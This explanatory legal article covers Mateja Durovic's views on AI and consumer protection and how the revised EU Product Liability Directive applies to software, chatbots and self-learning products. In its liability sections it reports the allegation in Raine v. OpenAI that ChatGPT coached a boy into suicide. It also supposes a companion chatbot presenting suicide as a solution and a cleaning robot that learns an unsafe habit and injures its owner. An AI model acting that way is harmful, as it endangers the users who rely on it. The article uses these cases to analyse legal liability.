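# Mateja Durovic on product liability for AI systems and the revised EU Product Liability Directive

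## Who is Mateja Durovic, and what has he said about AI and consumer protection?

Mateja Durovic (Đurović in Serbian) is a scholar of consumer law and technology who held a chair at King's College London until he became a judge of the European Court of Human Rights in September 2024. Much of his work concerns how artificial intelligence (AI) affects people who buy goods and services. He has said that, as a general standard, consumers should have the same level of protection whatever technology a trader uses. Product liability law, which decides when the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm it causes, is now a test of that standard because the European Union (EU) has rewritten its 1985 rules to cover software and AI.

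### Product liability and the two proposals of 2022

Under fault-based liability, a defendant must pay compensation only if it was careless or acted wrongly, while strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. If a cleaning robot overheats and sets fire to a flat, a tenant bringing a fault-based claim has to show what the manufacturer did wrong, for instance that it skipped a safety test a careful firm would have run. In a strict liability claim, the manufacturer may owe compensation even if its engineers took every reasonable care.

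Strict liability still leaves the tenant with a good deal to prove. Under Council Directive 85/374/EEC (the 1985 Directive), the first EU law on the subject, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it is less safe than people may reasonably expect. So the tenant must show that the fire started in the robot and not in the socket behind it, and that the robot was less safe than a buyer could reasonably expect. This duty to prove a fact or lose the case is called the burden of proof. The 1985 Directive in theory spares claimants the trouble of proving fault, but *Products liability in the European Union* (Advocate Magazine, 2025), an article for practising lawyers, concludes that in practice this "has rarely worked".

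Proof gets harder still when even the maker of a system cannot readily explain how it reached an output. On 28 September 2022 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published two proposals that responded to this difficulty, among others. COM(2022) 495 revised the 1985 Directive, and COM(2022) 496 was the AI Liability Directive proposal. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright explains in *Artificial intelligence and liability* that the revised product rules dealt with strict liability claims and the AI Liability Directive proposal with fault-based ones. Both concerned claims outside contract, and a buyer could still sue the seller for breach of contract.

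Only the revision of the product rules became law, as Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of 23 October 2024 (the 2024 Directive). De Luca (2023), in *Revised Product Liability Directive*, a European Parliament research service briefing updated to February 2025, says it was published on 18 November 2024 and entered into force on 9 December 2024. The 2024 Directive covers software, including AI systems, and lightens the burden of proof in certain circumstances. The Commission listed the AI Liability Directive proposal for withdrawal on 11 February 2025. According to Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive*, the proposal's position in Europe had been precarious from the start.

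A directive binds the member states to a result and leaves each of them to pass its own legislation, a step that EU lawyers call transposition. The deadline for the 2024 Directive is 9 December 2026, as the law firm BTO notes in *Product liability refresh*, so no member state was late as of 5 December 2026. If a state misses the deadline, the directive gives injured people no direct claim against a private company. They would have to rely on the state's older law, which its courts must read in line with the directive as far as they can. The 2024 Directive governs only products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so if a robot sold in 2025 burns down a flat in 2028, the 1985 Directive still applies to the claim.

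### A career in consumer law

Durovic was one of Serbia's three candidates in the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Election of judges to the European Court of Human Rights* (2024), which includes his curriculum vitae. He studied law in Belgrade and Cambridge and received his doctorate from the European University Institute in Florence in 2014. In 2012 and 2013 he worked in the European Commission's Legal Service, on a team whose work included consumer protection. After teaching in Hong Kong for two years, he joined King's College London as a lecturer in July 2017, and by 2023 he held its Chair in Law and Technology. He was a principal investigator at a British research centre on protecting citizens online, and he describes himself as principal academic adviser to the Commission's law reform project on digital fairness.

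His King's College London profile, *Professor Mateja Durovic*, also lists consultancies for the United Nations, for the Commission, which drafts EU consumer law, and for BEUC, the umbrella body of European consumer organisations and the main group lobbying the Commission to strengthen that law.

Durovic took up his post as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights on 16 September 2024, according to the court's *Mateja Đurović*. The court, based in Strasbourg, is part of the Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, and it applies the European Convention on Human Rights. The Court of Justice of the European Union in Luxembourg has the final say on what EU directives mean. Durovic's judicial post therefore gives him no authority over the interpretation of the 2024 Directive, and his views on AI and consumers carry only scholarly weight.

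### Technological neutrality, and its price

The standard comes from his chapter *AI and Existing EU Consumer Law* (2024), in a Cambridge handbook. According to its published summary, new technologies disrupt traditional consumer protection, for example through consumer profiling and the trade in personal data, and AI poses a particular challenge. Durovic argues that consumer law should be technologically neutral, so that the level of protection holds whatever the technology. He also argues that the requirements of consumer law "must never be seen as obstacles" to innovation, and he thinks the right balance between consumer protection and innovation remains hard to find.

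Neutrality could mean that the same rule applies to every product, or that every consumer ends up equally well protected, which may call for different rules. For example, requiring consumers to prove a defect in the same way for a kettle and for an AI system that nobody can readily explain treats the two products identically but leaves the AI user worse off. Durovic writes of the *level* of protection, which fits the second meaning better. If that reading is right, special rules for AI could be compatible with neutrality, or even necessary to it. This is an inference from his wording, as he does not draw this conclusion about product liability in the summary.

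The remark about obstacles is ambiguous. Durovic might be advising industry to stop seeing consumer law as an obstacle, or warning legislators not to make it one. His reference to a balance between two values suggests the warning, since a balance implies that each side may have to give something up. The summary doesn't explain how to strike that balance. A manufacturer who fears open-ended liability and a consumer group that wants claims to be easier to prove could both cite the chapter in their favour.

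The section headings of his chapter in *The Cambridge Handbook of AI and Consumer Law*, edited by DiMatteo, Poncibó and Howells, give some idea of how he develops the argument. They run from "AI, a Blessing or a Curse?" through the current legal framework to a part on possible change, which covers the risk-based approach, data protection, profiling and credit scoring. Liability does not appear in any of the headings, but other contributors cover it. Michel Cannarsa's chapter on tort law has a section on each of the two directives, and Stefan Wrbka and Mark Fenwick write on liability for autonomous systems.

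### Gaps in the existing law

His joint work gives a more concrete example of what he considers a gap in protection. *Nothing to Be Happy about* (Durovic and Watson, 2021) examines emotional AI, which infers a person's state of mind from signals such as face, voice, gait, heart rate or choice of words. A customer service line can detect an angry caller and pass the call to a human agent, and a car can respond to signs of tiredness in its driver. A trader can also use this capability to nudge someone who seems sad towards a little "retail therapy".

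Durovic and Watson find that EU data protection law protects emotions poorly. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives extra protection to special categories of personal data, such as data that reveal political views, but emotions are not on the list. Biometric data are on it only when used to identify a particular person, so a heart-rate reading used to infer sadness is not covered. Durovic and Watson consider whether emotions might count as health data, but worry that this would stretch the category too far. They conclude that amending the list would give the most legal certainty.

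Durovic and Watson are more critical of the Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act, the EU's general regulation of AI systems. The proposal defined emotion recognition by its use of biometric data, so a customer's protection would have depended on the technique used. A shop that read her mood from her face would have had to tell her so, while a shop that inferred the same mood from other kinds of data would not have had to. Durovic and Watson do not call this a breach of technological neutrality, but it illustrates well what the later chapter objects to. They ask for both broader general rules and sector-specific changes. This bears on the two possible meanings of neutrality, since they evidently do not want everything treated identically.

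Durovic and Watson also object to the proposed ban on manipulative AI. It applied to systems that use subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour, and they criticise this wording because it presupposes intent and disregards the effect. The ban also left out economic harm, a gap that EU law on unfair commercial practices partly fills, and its closed list of vulnerabilities did not include temporary emotional states. Several of these points follow a 2021 paper by BEUC, which the article cites throughout. The AI Act that the EU adopted in 2024 addressed the objection about intent by banning manipulative practices that have either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour.

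Durovic and Watson's complaint about intention is the part of the article closest to liability law. A rule based on what a system did to someone, rather than on what its maker intended, has something in common with strict liability. But the resemblance is limited, because they were asking which practices the law should forbid, not who should pay after an accident. The usual question in a fault-based product claim is also whether the maker was careless, since manufacturers rarely intend their products to cause harm.

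Until better legislation arrives, the article relies on traders' existing duties to inform consumers. Traders must tell buyers about the main characteristics and functionality of goods, and both could cover emotion recognition. If a later software update adds the feature, EU law on digital content entitles the consumer to clear notice of the change. The authors have doubts about this remedy, because traders already have to disclose so much that adding more may not leave buyers better informed.

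In *A Consumer Law Perspective on the Commercialization of Data*, Durovic and Lech go further in questioning what consumers can really agree to. EU consumer law rests on consent and autonomy, and assumes that people read, understand and choose. Durovic and Lech argue that automated decisions on a mass scale undermine this assumption and also create risks of discrimination and loss of privacy. They consider the New Deal for Consumers, a package of reforms the Commission proposed in 2018, a step in the right direction that fell short because it kept relying on consent and did too little against indirect discrimination. Although they distrust consent, information is still an important part of their remedy. They want competition, consumer and data protection law to work together so that consumers can be properly informed on the points that matter.

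In *A Legal Framework for Using Smart Contracts in Consumer Contracts*, Durovic and Willett (2023) extend the same concern to contracts that software performs and enforces automatically. They want machines to be "servants, not masters", as their subtitle puts it, and argue that the shift of power from people to machines must not undermine the values of consumer law, which start from the consumer's position as the weaker party.

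These articles deal mainly with how traders treat consumers and what consumers know and agree to. Product liability starts later, with an injury, and it can protect a passer-by who never bought anything. Durovic's concern for the weaker party applies readily to product liability, but his preferred tools fit it less well, because a clear notice does little for someone the product has already injured.

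### Where the record stops

Durovic has published assessments of the 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the GDPR's treatment of emotions, the EU rules on unfair commercial practices and pre-contractual information, and the New Deal for Consumers. A search found no statement by him on the 1985 Directive, the 2024 Directive or the AI Liability Directive proposal. He reports more than sixty publications in his curriculum vitae and highlights eleven. These cover subjects such as data protection, unfair contract terms and the regulation of AI, and none of their titles refers to product liability. The search did not cover the full text of all sixty, so it may have missed a passing remark.

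Timing partly explains this silence. Durovic became a judge five weeks before the 2024 Directive was signed and five months before the Commission abandoned its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. His handbook chapter appeared online on 21 October 2024, two days too early to discuss the directive in its final, signed form. But both proposals had been public since September 2022, and for almost two years after that he was a full-time academic in a neighbouring field. Specialisation is the likelier explanation for those years, since product liability belongs to tort law and his subjects are contracts, commercial practices and data.

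While serving as a judge, he spoke about courts' use of AI at a conference in Strasbourg on 24 June 2025. The speech appears in the Council of Europe's *The system of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025). He expected AI to improve speed, consistency and access to justice. One of his main worries was that AI systems often cannot explain how they reach their results, and he told the audience, "A judgment that cannot be explained is a judgment that cannot be accepted." He wanted AI to assist judges without replacing them.

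In that sentence, Durovic was defending a court's duty to give the parties reasons for its decision. He did not say in the speech that a manufacturer should be liable for whatever its AI system cannot explain. Manufacturers have never owed their customers an account of how a product works inside, only a product that is safe enough. He also did not discuss whether the opacity of an AI system should change what each side has to prove.

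## Should strict product liability cover software and AI?

Durovic comes closest to treating AI as a dangerous product when he and Watson remark on toys in *Nothing to Be Happy about*. They cite Andrew McStay, who studies emotional AI, for the point that a toy able to read a child's emotions may affect the child's development without anyone intending it. They use the example to support their objection to the intent requirement in the proposed AI Act, and don't ask whether the toymaker should pay for any harm.

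Durovic's standard of technological neutrality suggests that strict liability ought to cover software, though he has not drawn that inference himself. Under that standard, a child burned by an overheating toy should have the same claim whether the fault was in the wiring or the code.

The inference is weaker where an AI system replaces a person or a publication. A patient who gets bad advice from a doctor normally has to prove that the doctor was careless, and a reader who gets it from a newspaper has no strict liability claim against the publisher. Neutrality therefore gives little guidance on a medical chatbot until someone decides whether to compare it with a faulty thermometer or a mistaken doctor.

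### Movables, and a newspaper

The 1985 Directive defined a product as any movable, even one built into something else, and explicitly included electricity. Software inside a device caused little difficulty. If bad code lets a cleaning robot's battery overheat, the robot is an unsafe movable, so nobody has to decide whether the code itself is a product.

Suppose instead that the tenant downloads a charging app from another company, and the app causes the fire. To bring a strict liability claim against that company, she must persuade a court that a download is a movable. The company could argue that the legislators mentioned electricity because intangible things must be expressly included. The tenant could reply that the inclusion of electricity shows a product need not be tangible. Rimkutė (2025) writes in *The New EU Product Liability Directive* that such doubts about digital goods led the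 EU to replace the 1985 Directive.

The Court of Justice addressed a closely related question in *KRONE-Verlag* (C-65/20), decided on 10 June 2021. An Austrian newspaper had recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and mistakenly told readers to leave it on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who kept it on for about three hours suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and was unrelated to the paper as a physical object.

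The case concerned a printed newspaper, but a lot of software also causes harm by giving people false information. Rimkutė considers the ruling still valid under the 2024 Directive.

### What the 2024 Directive counts as a product

Article 4(1) of the 2024 Directive still defines products as movables, but now includes software, raw materials and digital manufacturing files, such as the design that a 3D printer follows. It does not define "software". The European Law Institute, which drafts and comments on European legislation, describes this omission as deliberate in *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026).

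The Directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, list operating systems, firmware, computer programs and AI systems as examples of software. It makes no difference whether the user installs the software or uses it through the cloud. The recitals also treat the developer of software, including the provider of an AI system, as a manufacturer, so the company behind the charging app is now in much the same position as the company that built the robot.

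The Directive does not cover services, except for "related services". These are digital services without which a product could not perform one or more of its functions, such as the live traffic data in a navigation system. The manufacturer must also control the service, either by supplying it or by consenting to someone else supplying it. Recommending another firm's service does not count as control.

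The Directive also excludes free and open-source software, but Stevens (2025) points out in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* that this applies only to software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes code for anyone to use and improve does not become a manufacturer. If a company builds that code into a robot and sells the robot, the company, not the volunteer, is liable for a defect in the code.

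Software can count as commercial even when it is free. Rimkutė notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data is generally commercial, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. A company that gives away an AI model to attract customers for its paid services might also struggle to rely on the exclusion, since the recitals require an economic or business character but not a price.

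The revised Directive does not treat pure information as a product. Its recitals give media files, e-books and "mere source code" as examples, so a program printed out as text is information, while the same program running on a phone is a product. This distinction is much harder to apply to a chatbot, which is software whose whole output is information, than to an e-book.

### Who can be sued, and for which losses

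The Directive aims to ensure that an injured person can always find one business in the supply chain to hold liable, according to Chambers and Partners' *The EU's approach to AI liability*. The first candidate is the manufacturer, which includes a company that sells someone else's product under its own name. The maker of a defective component, including software, can be liable alongside the manufacturer. A firm can also be liable if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then supplies it. This could apply to a company that retrains another developer's AI model and changes how it behaves.

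If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, the claimant can sue the fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or dispatches the goods. Kennedys' *A new liability framework for products and AI* lists these providers and online marketplaces among the new potential defendants. A distributor is liable only if it fails to name someone further up the supply chain within a month of being asked. A marketplace is liable only if it fails to do so and also appears to the average consumer to be the seller.

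This chain works better for physical goods than for downloaded software. When a developer on another continent supplies an app directly to users, no warehouse handles it and there may be no importer, so an injured person may have a good claim against a company she can't easily reach. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) proposes making a single operator responsible for each high-risk AI system under a form of strict liability. This is meant to answer the criticism that liability for defects is not truly strict.

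Only natural persons can claim, and only for losses on a closed list. The list starts with death and personal injury, and injury now expressly includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. The recitals describe this as certified harm that affects the victim's general state of health and could require treatment, so distress short of an illness does not qualify. The European Law Institute warns that this may be narrower than the general concept of damage in some national laws.

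The Directive covers damage to property unless the owner used the property only for work. The tenant can claim for her furniture and for a laptop she used for work and at home, but not for the robot itself, because the Directive excludes the defective product. The Directive protects data less. She can claim if faulty software destroys or corrupts her family photographs, but not if it leaks them, and she can't claim for data she also used for work.

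The Directive does not cover financial loss that does not follow from one of these kinds of damage, such as money lost through flawed investment software. The European Law Institute adds that discrimination, manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, all typical harms of AI, will often go uncompensated too. These are the harms Durovic writes about most. The Directive treats software as a product, so defects in code fall under the same liability rules as defects in wiring, as his principle seems to require. But it does little for a consumer whom an emotion-reading system has pushed into spending money.

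### Chatbots and social media

American claimants are already testing how far product liability reaches. In the *K.G.M.* case, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable over the design of their platforms and their failure to warn of the risks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a boy who killed himself allege that ChatGPT coached him into it. The European Law Institute expects similar claims in Europe and has published a paper on how the 2024 Directive might apply to them. The Institute's own 2022 draft influenced the Directive, so it knows the text well but is not a fully detached critic. Durovic's CV lists him as a member of the Institute, but he is not one of the paper's seven authors.

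The Directive covers software supplied as a service but not a service that merely uses software. To separate them, the Institute proposes asking who the software's main user is. A person who buys a car drives it herself, whereas a taxi passenger buys a journey from a company that uses a car. With software, a court would look at who chose the program for the task, who decides when to run it, who enters the prompts or data, and who first checks the result.

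A companion chatbot is a product under these criteria. A lonely user chooses it, decides when to use it, types the messages and is the first to judge the replies. If it presents suicide as the solution to his problems and he is badly injured in an attempt, the provider could be liable as a manufacturer. The Institute reaches the same result for a phone app that examines a photograph of a mole and wrongly tells the user not to worry. When a hospital uses an AI system to examine tissue for cancer, the hospital is the user and provides the patient with a service. The system is still a product, however, and its developer could owe the patient compensation.

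Unlike a car, a chatbot usually stays on the provider's servers, where the provider can change it between messages. The Institute explains strict liability by the gap between supply and use, which gives a manufacturer the chance to remove defects beforehand. That gap is small for a chatbot, but it would be odd to treat the provider more leniently for that reason, since continuing control makes a defect easier to fix. The Institute offers its test only tentatively, until the Court of Justice rules.

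*KRONE-Verlag* is relevant again here because a chatbot's reply is information. The Institute distinguishes content that a system merely displays from content that results from the system's own workings, and illustrates this with a variation on the horseradish case. A user posts the remedy on a social network and types eight hours instead of eight minutes. If the platform simply shows the post, it deserves the same protection as the newspaper. It loses that protection if its AI composes the recipe from various sources and gets the time wrong, or if a badly trained algorithm passes over several correct versions and shows only the wrong one.

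This distinction would protect someone who follows an AI-written recipe better than someone who follows the same words in a newspaper, which is hard to reconcile with technological neutrality. One defence is that the newspaper reader can look for a careless author or editor to hold responsible, while nobody wrote the chatbot's sentence. A court might accept this defence, or it might apply the recital literally, since the statement that information is not a product makes no exception for machine-generated information.

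Social media platforms are harder to bring under the Directive, because choosing and ordering posts may well be a service. The Institute sees two possible solutions. One relies on *Veedfald* (C-203/99), a 2001 case about a defective fluid that a Danish hospital authority had made for its own use in a kidney transplant. The authority had never sold the fluid, but the Court of Justice still applied the product rules to it. By analogy, a platform that developed its own moderation software could be liable as the software's manufacturer, even if the Directive does not cover the service that uses it. The Institute accepts that the court might refuse to separate the software from a service with which it is so closely integrated.

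The other approach treats the app on the user's phone as the product, which it plainly is, and the feed as a related service that forms part of it. The Institute wonders whether this is too far-fetched. It does look strained, because a claimant who became depressed after months of negative posts would be complaining about the feed, not really about the app.

A claim that falls within the Directive could still fail. The claimant must have suffered a recognised illness or a physical injury, and in the worst cases the direct cause of the harm is the victim's own act. A teenager may also have had other troubles, such as bullying at school. EU law does not specify how far a defendant is liable for harm that its software prompted someone to cause, so the result may differ between member states.

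### Cost and insurance

Industry's main objection to strict liability for software concerns cost and insurance. The European Centre for International Political Economy (ECIPE), a Brussels think tank, is among those who have raised it. One release of a program can reach millions of users, so a single mistake could lead to a huge number of claims. Insurers have little experience of such claims and may charge high premiums or refuse cover. Large companies can afford the premiums, but small ones may drop useful features or stay out of the European market.

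The 2024 Directive gives this worry some support because it removes two limits on liability. The 1985 Directive let member states set a cap of €70 million or more on a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by identical items with the same defect, and it excluded property damage below €500. The new Directive's one concession to small software firms is that a manufacturer that builds their code into its product can agree by contract not to recover from them compensation it has paid to an injured person.

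The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law of England and Wales, offers a reply in its *Product Liability Terms of Reference* (2025). It says that a sound liability regime allows insurers to price the risks of new technology properly, which gives businesses and users more confidence. Insurers were among the groups that told the Commission the existing regime needed reform.

This is a good argument for clear rules, and the 2024 Directive is much clearer than its predecessor for software such as the charging app. It gives insurers much less guidance on chatbots and social media. The reply also does not show that the cost will be small. A stronger point against the objection is that the cost exists anyway, because if the app's developer does not pay for the burned flat, the tenant or her insurer will. No claims have arisen under the new rules yet, so it is too early to judge whether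 premiums will be affordable.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain has kept the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which put the 1985 Directive into national law. The Act defines a product as goods or electricity, and the law firm Pinsent Masons describes the Act as covering physical products. Lawyers are now arguing over whether it might also cover social media, and Lambert sets out the debate in *Is social media a defective product?*

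Northern Ireland, which still follows EU rules on many goods, is due to adopt the 2024 Directive by 9 December 2026, according to CMS's *Product Liability reform*. If it does, a person injured by a faulty app could have a strict liability claim in Belfast, while the same claim in Liverpool might fail because the app is not "goods".

As of 5 December 2026, reform for England and Wales is at the consultation stage. According to the Law Commission's *Product liability*, the consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and runs until 14 January 2027. The Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and any change would then need legislation.

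The Law Commission's provisional definition of a product includes software and AI systems, however they are supplied. It also lists the design components and features of social media and other online platforms. English claimants would therefore avoid much of the argument over products and services that the European Law Institute has to make under the EU text. The Law Commission also proposes compensation for destroyed or corrupted data and a new framework for psychiatric harm. It would allow claims against online marketplaces and fulfilment service providers as well.

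Other British proposals concern losses that product liability was not designed to cover. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* that powerful AI developers are far too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. Treating developers as manufacturers would help people physically injured by such a system, but the committee was mainly concerned with discrimination and privacy.

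In its budget of 28 October 2026, the government promised a consultation on who should be liable for cyber breaches, which would build on the Law Commission's review. Martin (2026), in *UK to look at making software companies liable for cyber breaches*, mentions an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost the British economy £1.9 billion. Neither the 1987 Act nor the 2024 Directive would make a software supplier pay for a carmaker's lost production, because that is a business loss.

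## When is an AI system that keeps learning defective?

Durovic does not seem to have written about defects in AI products, but the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) shares the premise of his *AI and Existing EU Consumer Law*. According to its recitals, claimants should enjoy the same level of protection "irrespective of the technology involved", and the reform should also encourage people to take up AI. How much protection claimants get depends largely on what "defective" means.

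Suppose the cleaning robot learns from experience. When it left the factory, it kept a safe distance from people, but after eight months in the flat it has learned to finish sooner by passing close behind anyone standing at the sink. One evening the tenant steps back, falls over it and breaks her wrist. No part has failed, and the code runs as intended. Yet the robot no longer behaves like the one she bought, and few people have a settled idea of how safe such a robot should be.

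### The test in Article 7

Under Article 7 of the revised Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. The reference to legal requirements is new, so breaking a binding safety rule can now be enough to make a product defective. The test concerns safety, not usefulness, so a cleaning robot is not defective just because it leaves crumbs behind. Usefulness matters only for products meant to prevent harm, such as smoke alarms.

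The relevant expectations are those of the public at large, not the tenant's own. A court considers all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presented the product and who will use it, so a robot for small children must meet a higher standard. A warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers must also allow for some misuse, such as a lapse of concentration.

Buiten, whose economic analysis of AI defects deals with the Commission's 2022 proposal, doubts that the public has accurate expectations of AI. Some people trust it too much, as crashes involving inattentive Tesla drivers suggest, and others distrust it. If courts followed public opinion, the standard for makers of a new technology would be easy when expectations were low and harsh when they were inflated. Buiten thinks the test may work properly only once people are used to these systems. The word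 "entitled" reduces this problem because a judge decides what people may reasonably expect and doesn't have to measure what they actually expect, though the judge still needs some basis for that decision.

### Learning, connections and control

A court must consider how any ability to learn after sale affects the product. Buiten observed that this factor could extend liability or limit it, because a manufacturer might argue that anyone who buys a learning robot should expect it to behave unpredictably. Under the recitals, however, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm".

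The European Law Institute, citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, suggests that a hazardous ability to learn could itself be the defect. On that view, the tenant's robot was already defective in the shop, because its designers had set no safe distance that it would keep regardless of what it learned. The tenant would still have to show that the robot was less safe than people could expect, even though the recital, taken literally, would make the manufacturer pay for any harm caused by unexpected behaviour. This is because recitals only help to interpret a directive's articles.

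The court must also consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with this one. If the robot takes commands from a smart speaker, its maker has to plan for garbled commands. A product that becomes dangerous when its internet connection drops may be defective too.

A court deciding whether the robot is defective considers cybersecurity requirements that affect safety. If a hacker takes over the robot through a weakness that makes it defective, the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the tenant by blaming the hacker. But a court may reduce her compensation if she carelessly failed to install an update that would have prevented the attack.

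The date for judging safety has changed as well. Under the 1985 Directive, courts looked at the moment the product went into circulation. If the manufacturer keeps control afterwards, they must now also consider the moment that control ended. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through another company. A robot sold in 2027 might therefore have to meet the safety expectations of 2030. However, a product is not defective merely because someone has since brought out a better one or a better version of its software.

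### How many mistakes are too many?

An app that checks photographs of moles will miss some cancers, as dermatologists do. The European Law Institute stresses that harm alone does not prove a defect, because the public is not entitled to expect absolute safety. Defects are exceptional in traditional products, but software always has some errors, many of them unavoidable. The Institute interprets Article 7 as concerned with how software behaves, so a patient whose cancer the app misses needs a standard to judge that behaviour against, but does not have to find the faulty code.

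One possible test is to compare the system with a careful human. In *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, Izquierdo Grau describes Karni Chagal-Feferkorn's proposal to compare an algorithm's decision first with that of a person taking average care, and then with the one its programmer or manufacturer would have made. This test suits a system that takes over a human task. By inference, it also seems to fit Durovic's standard, because the change of technology would not lower the level of safety.

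AI systems are hard to compare with people because they make different mistakes. Buiten cites a Tesla on autopilot that failed in 2016 to detect the white side of a trailer against a bright sky. A careful driver would probably have seen the trailer, so the car would be defective by that standard even if the system has fewer accidents overall. Some scholars would judge the system's average performance instead, but a system could then pass despite an obvious flaw that its developer could easily have fixed. Buiten also notes that courts have sometimes accepted expectations higher than a product's statistical safety.

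A court could instead compare the system with other AI systems, but the first product of its kind has no comparable systems. Where they do exist, falling short of the best one cannot be enough to make a system defective, because nearly every product on the market would then be defective.

In design cases, American courts usually ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk. If a fixed minimum distance from people would have cost little, the robot's maker would struggle to explain why it left one out. Buiten likes that this test lets courts consider how severe the harm could be and how the manufacturer tested the product. But sometimes no safer design exists, and an outsider will find it hard to prove that a company should have chosen a different algorithm.

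Some national courts in the EU have also weighed risks against benefits. According to the European Law Institute, it will remain unclear whether EU law permits this until the Court of Justice decides. Buiten wants courts to rely more on regulation and certification, where experts can weigh costs and benefits in advance, although a product can meet an industry standard and still be defective. For self-learning products, the most useful test seems to be whether a safer design was feasible, because courts would then examine the limits on learning, which the designers controlled.

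### Pacemakers and copies of a model

In *Boston Scientific* (C-503/13 and C-504/13), the Court of Justice allowed a finding of defect without proof that the particular device was faulty. EU Law Radar's *Case C-503/13, Boston Scientific Medizintechnik GmbH* sets out the facts. Two patients in Germany had received pacemakers of the same type. Five years later the manufacturer issued an urgent safety warning, and surgeons replaced both devices. The patients' insurer sued over the cost. The insurer's expert evidence put the risk of premature failure at 17 to 20 times the normal level, but nobody had shown that either pacemaker was faulty.

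In *Don't skip a beat*, Sanchez-Graells quotes the judgment of 5 March 2015, which reasoned that patients who depend on devices such as pacemakers are particularly vulnerable and can expect especially high safety, and that the devices in the case had an "abnormal potential for damage". A court could therefore classify every device in the same group or production series as defective. The manufacturer also had to cover the surgery to replace the pacemakers. Sanchez-Graells fears that manufacturers will pass such costs on and that poorer patients will be unable to afford the devices.

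The recitals of the 2024 Directive include a version of this rule, for a product from the same series as one "already proven to be defective". It is unsettled whether the rule also covers identical copies of one AI model, but the argument for applying it is in one respect stronger for software. A production fault may affect only some pacemakers in a series, whereas copies of a model that has stopped learning are identical. If one copy reliably fails in a certain situation, the others should too, so evidence from someone else's accident could help a claimant prove her case.

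Often, though, the copies share only an error rate. The insurer could compare the pacemakers with a normal failure rate, and a claimant suing an AI developer needs a similar baseline. Copies that learn separately also come to behave differently, so a robot in Lyon may learn a dangerous habit that another copy in Ghent never does. Both robots would still share the design that allowed the habit to develop, and if that design is the defect, the court's reasoning could apply to both. If the machines pool their data, as Izquierdo Grau describes for fleets of autonomous vehicles, the habit may spread from one to the others.

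The court's emphasis on vulnerable patients limits the ruling further. *What constitutes defective product*, a commentary by the law firm Michelmores, calls the decision highly fact-specific. AI that controls an insulin pump is much closer to a pacemaker than AI that steers a vacuum cleaner is. The part of the ruling on replacement costs may also matter less for software, which manufacturers can often repair remotely.

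### Defects that appear after sale

A manufacturer normally escapes liability if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. This defence could defeat many claims about self-learning products, because their dangerous behaviour often develops after the sale.

Article 11 removes the defence where the defect comes from software, a related service or a substantial modification within the manufacturer's control. The recitals expressly include machine-learning algorithms. If the robot picked up its habit while the manufacturer could still update it, the manufacturer cannot avoid liability by arguing that the habit developed during the robot's eight months in the flat. The defence is also unavailable for a defect in another company's app that the manufacturer presents as part of its product, such as a video app for a smart television.

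The manufacturer also loses the defence if the product is defective because it lacks updates needed to keep it safe. The Directive does not oblige anyone to supply updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one may have to pay for the resulting harm. This does not apply if the manufacturer supplied the update and the owner failed to install it.

A manufacturer's liability is less clear after it ends support for a product. Control depends on the *ability* to supply updates, so a company that chooses to stop supplying them arguably remains in control. A company that can no longer update the robot may have lost control, but the tenant could still argue that the robot's unsafe ability to learn was there from the start.

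Learning can legally turn a product into a new one. If it substantially modifies the product, the ten-year period after which claims normally expire starts again. Unless product safety rules set another threshold, a modification is substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also affects the hazard the product poses.

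The Directive applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. A correction published in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. A robot sold earlier might arguably come under the new rules if it later changes enough to count as a new product.

### Defects nobody could have discovered

The development-risk defence protects a manufacturer that proves that scientific and technical knowledge could not have revealed the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, rather than the company's own knowledge. The relevant period now includes the time when the manufacturer keeps control of the product, so the maker of a connected robot has to follow research after the sale.

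Izquierdo Grau traces the defence to the debate over thalidomide, a drug sold in Germany from 1957 that caused malformations in about 4,000 babies. A 1976 draft of the EU rules would have made manufacturers liable even for undiscoverable defects. The European Parliament proposed an exemption in 1979, and the 1985 Directive adopted one but let member states opt out.

Durovic thinks the defence suits AI badly because developers know that a self-learning system may act unpredictably, so its unpredictability is not an unknown risk. He also argues that data from a whole fleet make a vehicle's decisions more predictable. This is less convincing, because even a lot of data may not show how a system will act in a rare situation. Chatzipanagiotis and Leloudas, whom he quotes, expect the defence to play a key role for automated vehicles.

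How useful the defence is to AI developers depends on what must be discoverable. If it fails whenever learning systems are known to go wrong sometimes, it is almost useless to them. If it fails only when the particular flaw could have been discovered, such as the robot's tendency to pass close behind people, developers might succeed quite often. The recital on unexpected behaviour helps claimants, but developers can also point to Article 11, which refers to whether "the defectiveness could be discovered".

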